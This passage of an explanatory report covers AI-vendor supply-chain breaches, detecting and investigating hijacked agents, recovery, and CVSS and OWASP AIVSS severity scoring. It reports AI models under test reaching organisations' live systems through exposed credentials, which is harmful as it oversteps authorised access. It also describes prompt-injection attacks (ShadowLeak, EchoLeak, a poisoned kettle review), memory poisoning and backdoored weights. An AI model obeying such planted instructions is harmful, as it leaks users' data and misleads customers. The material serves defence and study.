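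Klue hasn't said how many customers lost data. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, puts the number of confirmed victims at more than a dozen, several of which sell security products. One was the password manager LastPass. Thieves took its customers' contact details and support cases but did not reach their encrypted password vaults, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data*. An extortion group claimed 195 victims, which would be 39% of Klue's customers. That is possible, but the group had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

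This claim came from a second group, not the one that had robbed Klue's customers. The original thieves, who call themselves Icarus, told Klue that they were deleting the data. By then, according to Collins (2026) in *Unnamed hackers steal stolen data from Icarus hackers*, the second group had taken the data from Icarus and was making its own demands. A victim who relied on Icarus's promise would have gained very little.

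### Seven hundred customers and one supplier

Klue's chief executive said that in modern software "a single compromise can ripple across many organizations" (Nichols, 2026, *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*). A simple calculation shows how much this changes the pattern of losses.

Suppose 700 companies each run their own system, and each has an independent 1% chance of being breached in any year. An average of 700 × 0.01 = 7 companies would be breached each year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year differs from the average, is √(700 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.6. In most years, between four and ten companies would be breached, and a year with 30 would almost never happen.

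If all 700 companies instead entrust their tokens to one vendor, with a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes them all, the average is still 7 companies a year, but the standard deviation is 700 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 70. On average, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and all 700 companies lose their data in the remaining year.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two. If n companies each have a chance p of a breach, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' breaches, the standard deviation is

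√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation between any two companies (ρ) | Average breaches a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate systems) | 7 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
| 1 (one vendor exposes all) | 7 | 70 |

A correlation of 0.01 nearly triples the standard deviation. Companies could easily overlook a correlation that small, because it may come from a supplier that most of them don't know they share.

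Each company's own chance of a breach is 1% in every row, but an insurer that covers many of them would certainly care how many are breached together. A manager at a single company also has reason to care, because a shared breach can be worse for each victim. The vendor has hundreds of customers to inform, and thieves can try credentials from one company's data against another.

Sharing a vendor can still be the safer choice. A specialist probably guards tokens better than a firm of forty surveyors would. If the vendor's yearly chance of a breach were 0.2% instead of 1%, the average number of companies affected would fall from 7 a year to 1.4, though a breach would still affect all 700 at once. A shared vendor also makes it possible to respond for every customer together, as when Salesloft and Salesforce cut the thieves off from every Drift customer's Salesforce account on the same day.

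A store of 700 companies' access tokens will attract more capable thieves than one firm's mailbox, so a vendor's chance of a breach may rise as it gains customers. Most companies also use several vendors. If a firm uses ten, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing the firm's data, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 9.6%.

### Whether AI was incidental

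One objection is that these were ordinary software breaches at companies that happened to sell AI. Arcade.dev's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth hoarding problem* argues this about the Vercel case. It attributes the breach to a long-standing weakness in how companies store tokens, and finds no prompt injection, language model bug or flaw in MCP.

This is correct about how the thieves got in. No company has reported that the thieves manipulated Drift's chatbot, Context.ai's agents or Klue's models. They took credentials from servers, as thieves have done for decades. In November 2025 thieves entered many companies' Salesforce accounts through apps published by Gainsight, and that campaign, as Microsoft describes it, did not depend on AI. Other attackers got in without going through a vendor. They phoned employees, pretended to be IT support and persuaded them to connect a malicious app disguised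 as one of Salesforce's own tools.

AI products can still make this kind of breach more severe, because they give vendors more tokens and more powerful ones. Choda observes that AI productivity tools ask for broad permissions because they need to read mail, files and calendars to be useful. An agent that acts in other applications also needs permission to change things there.

An employee can also connect one of these tools to a work account in a few minutes, without a purchase or contract that others might notice. Choda considers this the main difference between the Vercel case and the Drift and Klue breaches, in which companies had connected the product deliberately. A single AI product may connect to many services. FINRA lists nine that customers could link to Klue, including Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and Zoom. Context.ai's agents reached their users' applications through another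 company's service, which added a supplier to the chain.

Of the three cases, Context.ai supports this argument most strongly, because an AI agent's need for wide access gave the employee a reason to click "Allow All". Drift supports it least, because a simple website form that saved enquiries to Salesforce might have needed a similar token. Neither Choda nor Microsoft compares the permissions of AI apps with those of other connected apps, so these cases don't show how large the difference is.

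### Tampered models and add-ons

Suppliers can also spread a breach through the components they distribute. If many companies build their assistants on the same downloadable model or install the same plug-in, an attacker who tampers with the original can affect them all. The attacker doesn't need the companies' access tokens, because each company runs the tampered component with its own permissions.

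Agent add-ons called skills are a particular worry because they consist partly of written instructions. A skill for tidying an inbox could include a sentence telling the agent to copy any password it finds into its notes, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would not flag it. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that open marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills, and that attackers have added large numbers of malicious ones despite official checks.

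One study compared ways of detecting malicious skills on 100 skills, 78 malicious and 22 harmless. The best conventional scanner missed 15% of the malicious ones, or about 12. Conventional tools missed 89% to 100% of attacks written as instructions, such as prompt injection. One tool detected none of nine skills designed to plant false material in an agent's memory.

A language model that read each skill in full classified all 100 correctly, but detection rates ranged from 35% to 95% across four models, so a company can't assume that the model it picks will do as well. The model also reads each skill without running it, so it could miss harm that appears only in use. Most of the skills tested were malicious, so the results measure how well the checks work but not how common malicious skills are.

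A malicious skill may be harder to withdraw than a stolen token. Salesforce could disconnect Drift for everyone in one step, but if a marketplace removes a malicious skill, each company that installed it still has to find the copies on its own agents and anything the skill added to the agents' memories.

### Who should hold the tokens

Vendors can encrypt the tokens they store, which makes them harder to use if a thief copies only the database. Encryption would probably have done little at Klue, because the intruder's code ran inside the service that used the tokens, and that service had to be able to decrypt them.

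Cloudflare recommends that companies restrict each connection to known internet addresses, so that a token works only from the vendor's own servers. Many of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the Drift thieves belong to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so this restriction would probably have blocked requests from those addresses. It would not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the vendor's systems.

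Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its connected services weekly. The thieves had been in its Salesforce account for about four and a half days before the final export, so a weekly change on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting them. But a weekly secret, like other short-lived credentials, does little to stop an intruder who still has access and can copy the new one.

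Another option is to keep the tokens away from the vendor. Context.ai's remaining product runs in each customer's own environment, so there is no shared store of tokens to steal. This suits a large company with a security team, but the surveyors would have to protect the tokens themselves and might well do it worse than the vendor.

Customers have little control over a vendor's internal habits. Before the breach, Klue could have answered a customer's security questions honestly without mentioning a credential from 2022, because it had apparently lost track of it. Klue has now banned the type of GitHub credential that the intruder used and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

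### Who may click "allow"

A company can require an administrator to approve any app that asks for broad access to work accounts. This rule would probably have stopped the Vercel attack before it reached Vercel, provided the administrator refused an unknown start-up's request for full access. It would also make the fake IT support calls much harder to pull off, because the employee on the phone could not connect the app. It would not have helped with Drift or Klue, because their customers had approved the connection on purpose.

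Requiring an administrator to approve every app can cause delays. If each request takes two weeks, staff will start pasting documents into personal accounts, where the company can see even less. A sensible compromise is to let employees approve apps that ask only for a name and email address, and to send requests for access to mail or files to an administrator who answers within a day or so.

### Finding the apps that already have access

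Vercel never paid Context.ai, so a vendor list based on invoices would have left it out. To find such apps, a company has to list every app that has permissions in the systems that grant access, such as Google Workspace or Salesforce. Microsoft recommends looking for apps that nobody has used for 90 days or more, since companies often connect an app for a single job and never remove it. Revoking an unused app's access takes almost no effort and leaves attackers one fewer way in.

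Each remaining app needs a named person who can say what it is for and when the company should disconnect it. The list can also help a company respond to a breach before the vendor notifies it. In June 2026, a company that knew it had connected Klue could have revoked the tokens as soon as it saw a report of the breach. Klue shut the intruder out on 12 June but did not notify the software company Autodesk, whose products turned out to be unaffected, until 16 June.

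FINRA goes further and tells brokerage firms to find out whether their critical vendors use Klue. This matters because, in the Drift case, a Cloudflare customer could lose a password through a chatbot on Cloudflare's website. But if a firm has 20 vendors and each has 20 of its own, there are up to 400 indirect vendors to follow. That is unrealistic for a firm of forty surveyors, which would do better to ask only its few most important suppliers about their vendors, and to keep passwords and keys out of support requests to any supplier.

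## Detection, investigation and recovery

A hijacked AI agent is hard to notice because it logs in with valid credentials, uses permitted tools and does much the same things as usual. Suppose a surveying firm's AI assistant sends 60 emails a day, 15 with a client file attached. If an attacker gets it to send a sixteenth file, the mail log shows an approved account sending an ordinary message. Only someone who knows that nobody asked for that file could tell that something is wrong.

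The firm could buy software that flags unusual actions, but some of the alerts would be false alarms. If the assistant makes 2,000 tool calls a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to check 20 false alarms a day, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. If the software flagged one real attack in a year, that alert would be among 7,300 false alarms. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the attacks that resemble normal work.

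In October 2026, CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, published a warning on its *Advisories* page about intrusions by AI models. AI developers had told the agency that models they were testing had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The models got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. None of the organisations detected the access. In every case, it came to light because the developer reviewed its own activity and disclosed what it found.

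The agents in these cases belonged to outsiders, so the victims' own AI systems had not failed, but the valid credentials hid the intrusions in the same way. The disclosed cases are also only those that a developer chose to report, which a thief would not have done.

### When data leaves from the provider's servers

A company may not be able to detect a theft even if it monitors all its own computers. *ShadowLeak*, a 2025 report by the security company Radware, demonstrated this with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material for reports. Users can give it access to their Gmail account and the web.

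The researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions to a mailbox that also held a message with an employee's personal details. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read both messages. It then sent the employee's name and home address to the researchers' server by opening a web address that contained them. The user clicked nothing and saw no sign of the leak.

In EchoLeak, the employee's application leaked the secret by requesting an image, so the company had some chance of recording the request. In ShadowLeak, the request went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so the customer's web filter, browser settings and laptop monitoring could neither block nor record it. Gmail's records might show that ChatGPT had read the messages, but the user had asked it to.

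After several failed attempts, Radware found a version of the attack that worked every time in repeated tests. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Nobody has reported a real victim, but this is weaker evidence than usual that nobody was harmed, because a victim would have had almost no way of noticing the attack and only OpenAI could have searched its records for similar requests.

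Radware recommends continuously checking an agent's actions against what the user asked for. Radware sells a product for protecting agents, but the advice is reasonable. A company can follow it only if the agent's provider supplies a record of each tool call and web request, so it should ask whether the provider does this before connecting the agent to its email.

### Reconstructing what happened

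Suppose a drilling contractor phones the surveyors in September to ask why they haven't paid an £18,000 invoice. According to the accounts, the AI assistant paid it three weeks ago, into a bank account the contractor doesn't recognise.

To explain the payment, an investigator needs to know what the office manager asked for and which emails, files and saved notes the software put in the prompt. They also need the model version and the details of every tool call, including the identity it used. Somebody also has to trace the effects, which may include a changed supplier record as well as the payment. If part of this record is missing, several explanations remain possible: an outsider manipulated the assistant, the model misread an invoice, an employee asked for the payment, or a thief used a stolen key without involving the assistant.

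Shared accounts make it especially hard to work out who was behind a payment. If five agents each work for the same 12 employees and all use one service account, the payment system records the same name for every payment. The investigator must then consider 60 combinations of agent and employee, as well as anyone who has copied the account's key.

Running the same request again may not reveal the cause either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a malicious email takes over the assistant on 30% of attempts. An investigator who replays it five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing nothing wrong and wrongly clearing the email. Twenty replays would reduce that chance to less than 0.1%, but only if the investigator has the complete original prompt and the same model, which the provider may have replaced since. Radware saw this variability in its tests,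 when ChatGPT's restrictions sometimes blocked a request and sometimes let it through.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that manipulated text may exist in an agent's context only briefly and disappear after the incident. A record made at the time is therefore much more useful than a later reconstruction. The paper recommends storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

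### What existing incident reports omit

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They found no security reporting standard for agents. Existing security schemes were designed for AI systems in general, where an incident may consist of one input and one output. An earlier framework covers agents, but it deals with incidents that don't involve an attack. It leaves out records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the work and how several agents communicated.

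Their proposed fields would help the surveyors' investigator in different ways.

| Information to record (Pustozerova and colleagues) | What it could settle about the £18,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Messages and the model's reasoning text | Whether anyone asked for the payment |
| Origin and version of outside data | Which document supplied the false bank details |
| Data read and changes written | When the details entered the assistant's memory |
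| Autonomy by design and in practice | Whether a person really approved the payment |
| Tools available and tools used, with inputs and responses | Exactly what the assistant told the payment system to do |
| Agent's identity, chain of delegation and access tokens | On whose behalf it acted, and with whose rights |
| Agents involved and messages between them | Whether another agent passed on the error |

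Incident reports are more useful when they have separate entries for how much autonomy an AI system was designed to have and how much it had in practice, because the two often differ. For example, a firm may set up an assistant so that a partner approves every payment, but the partner may then switch on automatic approval during a busy week. If the report described only the design, readers would wrongly conclude that a person had checked an invoice that the assistant paid automatically.

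The list has no separate entry for the model's version. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, would also record the version and each action that the surrounding software allowed or refused. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be compulsory. They based it on expert opinion and did not test it on a set of real incidents.

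Keeping so much information is risky because an intruder may find working keys in the logs, as happened at NEAR AI. The surveyors could record an identifier for each token instead of the token itself. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that somebody might attack a company just to make it reveal secrets in the report it then has to file. They distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses.

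Logs also have to last long enough. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs of certain systems for at least six months, but it doesn't say what to record about tool calls, memory or delegation. Suppose the false bank details arrived in a PDF on 10 January and the assistant saved them as a note. By September, a firm that deletes its logs after six months would still have the record of the payment, but not the record of where the note came from.

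### Compromises that survive a new password

Changing a password keeps out a thief who has the old one, but it does not remove a false note from the assistant's memory or a PDF with hidden instructions left among the client files. The assistant will read both again with its new credentials.

Attackers can also alter the settings that an agent loads when it starts. Matsuoka describes malware that spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026 and added commands to coding agents' settings, so that each new session ran a program that searched the computer for credentials. A developer who replaced the stolen credentials but left the settings alone could have had the new ones stolen the next time the agent started.

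*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested how reliably outsiders can plant false memories in AI assistants. Researchers put instructions into material that an assistant might read, such as documents and web pages, meant to make it save an invented fact about its user. In later sessions, they asked new questions and checked whether the false memory affected the assistant's replies or actions.

When the later question was related to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of attempts to influence a reply and 3.0% to 66.0% of attempts to make the assistant take an action. Matsuoka notes that the results depended heavily on the model and on the software managing its memory. When the question was unrelated, the success rate fell to at most 1% for replies and 5% for actions.

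A poisoned memory is hard to find by testing because it rarely affects answers to unrelated questions. If it affects 1% of those answers, an employee who asks 50 unrelated questions has about a 60% chance of seeing no sign of it. The surveyors' assistant could answer questions about site visits correctly for months and go wrong only when somebody pays the drilling contractor.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on public assistants. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. These figures probably overstate the danger from a new attack, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

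A memory poisoning attack succeeds only if a false entry is stored and then changes a later session, so the storage rate alone can overstate its success. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the two steps separately. If 90% of attempts store a false entry and 50% of those entries change a later session, the whole attack works 45% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that one earlier attack's storage rate of more than 95% came largely from idealised or controlled tests.

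Researchers have only recently begun to compare memory systems. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that unfold over several sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), published in November, tests five memory systems and found that poison spread in all of them. Two systems retrieved it in more than 80% of later tasks, while a third, Graphiti, did so in about 33%. A company can therefore reduce this risk somewhat by choosing more resistant memory software. Poison planted halfway through a series of tasks usually did less harm but still had an effect.

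An attacker might also tamper with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation. Clearing the assistant's memory would not remove the hidden behaviour, and further training does not reliably remove it either. In a test that Matsuoka cites, a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models that researchers had poisoned and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation, up to August 2026, that any released model had been tampered with in this way. For the surveyors, a poisoned note or document is a much more likely problem.

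### Putting things right, in order

The surveyors should first stop the assistant by cutting off its tools, since a typed instruction to stop might have no effect on a hijacked agent. They should then copy its current context, memory and logs before clearing anything, because a reset could destroy the only evidence of where the bank details came from.

The firm then needs to revoke every credential the assistant could use, including tokens held by its vendor, because they still work after the software is stopped. In the incidents that developers disclosed to CERT-In, agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so removing one intruder would not have kept the next one out. The surveyors should revoke the old credentials at once but issue new ones only after they have cleaned the system, in case something in it is still stealing credentials.

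Work that the assistant started may continue after the firm shuts it down. The assistant may have scheduled next week's payments, left emails in a queue or passed a task to another agent with its own credentials. If the firm recorded the chain of delegation, it can trace these tasks back to the original request. Otherwise someone has to search the bank account, the mailbox and every other connected system for pending work.

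Deleting the false note is not enough to clean the memory, because the assistant may have copied the bank details into a summary and could read the original PDF again. Matsuoka recommends isolating and rebuilding the memory, search indexes, summaries, start-up files and add-ons, with synchronisation switched off during the work. The firm should then check that no backup or other agent has reintroduced the poisoned content.

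Companies with several groups of agents may have to clean them all together. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka describes two groups in which an infection would die out if each group were on its own. Messages between the groups raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, so the infection would grow to about 2.4 times its starting level after ten rounds. Isolating the agents and protecting their stored settings lowers the factor to 0.381, which would leave about 6% of the infection after three rounds.

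The date of a backup also matters when restoring data. If the surveyors keep nightly backups for 30 days, every copy they have in September contains the false note from January. A copy from before 10 January would be clean but would lack eight months of genuine work. They would do better to keep the current client files, rebuild the assistant's memory from scratch and correct the records the assistant changed, provided their logs show which ones it changed.

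The slowest job is probably correcting decisions that people have already acted on. Suppose the assistant has made 300 supplier payments since January. If staff can see from the logs that the false note was in the prompt for 14 of them, they can check those 14 first. Without logs, they have to check all 300, and they may also have to contact clients and suppliers who received letters based on wrong information.

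Some of these effects are permanent, as a leak would be. The bank may recover the £18,000 if it is still in the thief's account, but after three weeks it has probably gone. Correcting a drawing won't move foundations that a builder has already poured using a wrong measurement, so the firm can only pay for the damage. A client who missed a deadline to bid for land because of a false date may never get another chance.

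Incomplete recovery is dangerous. CERT-In investigated criminals who used AI agents to attack Indian organisations for money, and found that victims who had only partly fixed their systems suffered larger attacks within days. According to *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the weaknesses were conventional ones, such as keys left in source code and configuration files.

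### Logs, backups and rehearsals

Logs reduce how much work staff must check after an attack, although they don't stop the attack itself. They are reliable only if the agent can't change them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, and Matsuoka recommends storage outside the agent's reach that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Such storage protects entries once the software has written them, but it can't supply records of actions that nobody logged, such as a web request from a provider's server.

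Backups help most when an agent has deleted or corrupted data, but they don't help with a leak. They should be stored under credentials that the agent doesn't hold, in versions that nobody can overwrite. PocketOS lost access to its backups because they were on the same volume as the database. The surveyors could protect their data cheaply by making a weekly copy under a separate account that only two partners can use. They should keep a few copies for a year or more, because a poisoned note can go unnoticed for longer than 30 days.

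Rehearsals show whether the recovery plan works. Matsuoka recommends testing whether a firm can find contaminated material, remove it and keep it from returning when systems restart or backups are restored. The surveyors could plant a harmless false note, such as the name of an imaginary office dog, then try to remove it and ask the assistant about the dog. They could also time how long it takes to switch the assistant off on a Friday evening, and check whether anyone still knows how to send invoices without it. Matsuoka's recommendations are sensible, but they are based on how attacks work, and Matsuoka offers no measurements from companies that have recovered from one.

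AI agents can also be easier to investigate than people. A clerk who paid the false invoice might remember only that "someone emailed about a new account", whereas a good log of an agent's actions would show the exact email, the search that found it and the time of the payment to the second. The Indian cases partly support this, since the developers later identified their agents' intrusions, which the victims had not noticed. The model's own explanation of its behaviour is less reliable than the log, as the PocketOS "confession" showed, but an investigator can compare the logged tool calls with the bank's records.

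Somebody has to turn on logging, keep the logs and have access to them. The surveyors can arrange this for the assistant they bought. If a trainee has connected the client files to a free assistant through a personal account, the firm may have no record.

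## How the factors combine and how severity is scored

Suppose someone posts a kettle review on an online shop's website. The review contains hidden instructions for any AI system that reads it to collect customers' details, send them to an outside address and refund as many orders as possible. The shop's support assistant reads reviews to answer questions about products, so it will eventually read this one. If the assistant always tries to follow the instructions, the harm depends on what the shop has connected to it.

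### One review, four assistants

An assistant that can only read public documents has no access to customer details and cannot send email or issue refunds. The attacker could still rewrite the review to make the assistant mislead customers, for example by giving them a fake helpline number. The shop can delete the review and correct the answer, but a customer who has already called the number may have lost money.

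Now suppose the shop lets the assistant read only the signed-in customer's record, and the database enforces that limit. The assistant still has no email access, but if the chat window loads web images, it can leak the customer's name and address through an image request, as in the EchoLeak attack. Each conversation exposes one customer, so the total depends on how long the review stays up. If 30 customers a day ask about the kettle, the attacker will have 210 records after a week.

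The shop then connects its whole database of 200,000 customers so that the assistant can find orders for people who haven't signed in. It also adds outgoing email so that the assistant can write to them. A single conversation can now expose every record. At 500 characters each, the records come to about 100 megabytes, which would fit in about ten emails with large attachments. The assistant could also email all 200,000 customers from the shop's real address and ask for their card numbers.

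Neither connection would have done as much harm alone. If the attacker had email but could reach only one record per conversation, each conversation would still expose only one person, and without email the attacker would have to extract the 200,000 records a few at a time through image requests. Matsuoka makes a similar point about compromised agents in general, that the combination of components can be catastrophic even though no single component is.

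Finally, the shop lets the assistant issue refunds without approval. At one $40 refund every two seconds, the shop would lose $1,200 a minute. Access to the customer database makes this easier, because the assistant can look up the genuine order number that each refund needs. But if the payment system returns money only to the card that paid, the attacker gains little, and the shop may get some of the money back from its customers.

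| What the assistant has | Reachable surface | Maximum completed effect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Product pages and the chat window | A fraudulent answer to each customer who asks | The shop can correct the answer, but not what a customer did because of it |
| One customer's record | The signed-in customer's record, and sites that supply images | Disclosure of one record per conversation | None, but each leak affects one person |
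| 200,000 records and outgoing email | Every customer record and any email address | Disclosure of the whole database, and fraudulent email to every customer | None |
| The same, plus unapproved refunds | The refund account as well | The same disclosure, plus refunds up to any limit in the payment system | Partial for the money, none for the data |

Connecting the database and email together increases severity the most. Refunds add a loss that the shop can measure and partly recover, so a manager who worries mainly about money might guard the refunds and overlook the greater danger.

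A small restriction can undo much of the increase. If the database returned at most 20 records per conversation, the assistant could still find any customer's order, but the largest possible leak from one conversation would be 10,000 times smaller.

### CVSS, the standard score

Security teams have to compare a flaw like this with hundreds of others. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard, specifies the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

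An analyst first rates how easy the vulnerability is to exploit. For example, an attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user rates as easier than one that needs an administrator's password. The analyst then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. These ratings produce the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case.

In CVSS version 4.0, analysts rate the losses twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, meaning anything else harmed as a result. The second rating can cover human safety. Version 3 had a single metric, Scope, for whether the harm spread beyond the vulnerable product. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming*, users found Scope confusing and hard to measure.

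The split between vulnerable and subsequent systems suits AI agents because they often do most of their harm to other systems. When the kettle review hijacks the shop's assistant, the assistant is the vulnerable system, and the customer database, the mail service and the payment system are subsequent systems. An analyst can record that the attack did little harm to the assistant but a great deal to the database.

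But CVSS leaves out much of what makes one breach worse than another. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, which maintains CVSS, places the number of customers affected and the money lost outside the system's scope. CVSS's impact ratings also have only three levels, so a leak of 2,000 records and a leak of 200,000 can both count as high.

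The base score is also the same for every customer of a product. A shop that lets its assistant read only public documents would see the same score as one that lets it issue refunds. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges users to adjust the score for their own controls and for how much the system matters to them, because the base score assumes the worst case, an environment without protections. The NVD supplies only base scores, so each shop has to make the adjustment itself.

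### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw in its Copilot assistant at 9.3 (critical), while the NVD scored it at 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists both ratings, which use CVSS version 3.1. Both organisations judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, without an account or any action by the user, and cause a high loss of confidentiality.

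Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about two ratings. Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable product (Scope) and that an attacker could also alter some data (Integrity). The NVD judged that neither was true. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing Scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low loss of integrity raises it to 9.3.

Both views of Scope are defensible. Copilot contained the flaw, but the secrets came from the employee's mail and files, which an analyst could treat either as part of Copilot or as separate systems. Under version 4.0, analysts would have to state which system suffered each loss, but they would still have to decide whether the mail and files were part of Copilot.

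Microsoft's entry also records that nobody had shown working exploit code and that an official fix existed. The optional adjustments for these facts lower Microsoft's score to 8.1. None of the three scores depends on whose assistant the attacker hijacked, although at a surveying firm one email might expose the 200 documents a trainee can read or the 40,000 a partner can read.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

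OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, has extended CVSS to agents with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025). Version 0.8, announced in March 2026, still appears to be the latest (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

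OWASP's reasoning starts from the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. Its example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw is dangerous. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic. AIVSS therefore takes the CVSS 4.0 score, C, and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

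Uplift = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

Score = (C + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if no attack is known. M is a mitigation factor, which is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has tested and can enforce. The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the final score cannot exceed 10.

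The table lists the ten factors, with one reasonable set of ratings for the shop's assistant. These ratings apply if the assistant keeps partial logs, remembers only the current conversation and always uses the same service account.

| Factor (OWASP) | What earns a full 1.0 | Documents only | One record | Database and email | Refunds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
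| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
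| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can change roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools, or write and run code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum (F)** | | **2.5** | **3.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |

OWASP works through ten cases of its own. In one, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The attack is difficult and does little direct damage, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP rates the factors at 6.5 in total and uses the default multiplier of 0.97. The uplift is therefore (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This raises the score to 7.1, which is rated high. Strong mitigation would reduce it to 7.08 × 0.67 = 4.7, which is rated medium.

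When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent before working on the technical flaw. This is sensible because a company can shorten an agent's memory or take away a tool, but it cannot fully patch prompt injection.

### Problems with the formula

Each factor counts equally, so a memory that lasts between sessions adds as much to the score as control of a company's cloud systems. OWASP publishes a table showing which factors matter most for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. The assistant with the shifted goal rates zero for tools and can only give wrong answers, yet it still reaches the high band.

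Adding the factors also misses how they combine. Giving the shop's assistant outgoing email and the freedom to use it adds 2.0 to its factor sum. The same change would add 2.0 for an assistant that reads only public documents, even though there would be nothing to steal. Connecting an assistant to 200,000 records instead of one adds nothing, because the sum counts the ability to read records regardless of how many there are.

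The formula has no direct term for the amount of data an agent holds. An analyst might partly account for it in the CVSS score by raising the loss of confidentiality from low to high, but more data would not raise the score any further. Two shops using the same assistant could easily get the same result even if one had 2,000 customers and the other 200,000. Unapproved refunds also do not change the factor sum in the table. An assessor might rate the tools at 1 instead of 0.5 because of them, but for a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3 this would add only 0.2.

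The threat multiplier mixes likelihood into severity. If nobody had demonstrated the goal-shifting attack, its score would be 4.7 instead of 7.1, even though a successful attack would do the same harm. OWASP treats a demonstration almost like a real attack because many attacks on agents consist of plain text, which anyone can copy, and because AI systems can turn a published description into a working attack. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't affect how much damage an attack does. CVSS also allows for known attacks, but it labels scores to show whether they include this adjustment.

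The mitigation factor can take the final score well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67. In another of OWASP's cases, an attacker takes over an internet-facing agent and uses it to infect a company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, which the uplift raises to 9.9. With strong mitigation, the score would fall to 6.6, or medium. Even the maximum score of 10 would fall to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can rate as high or critical.

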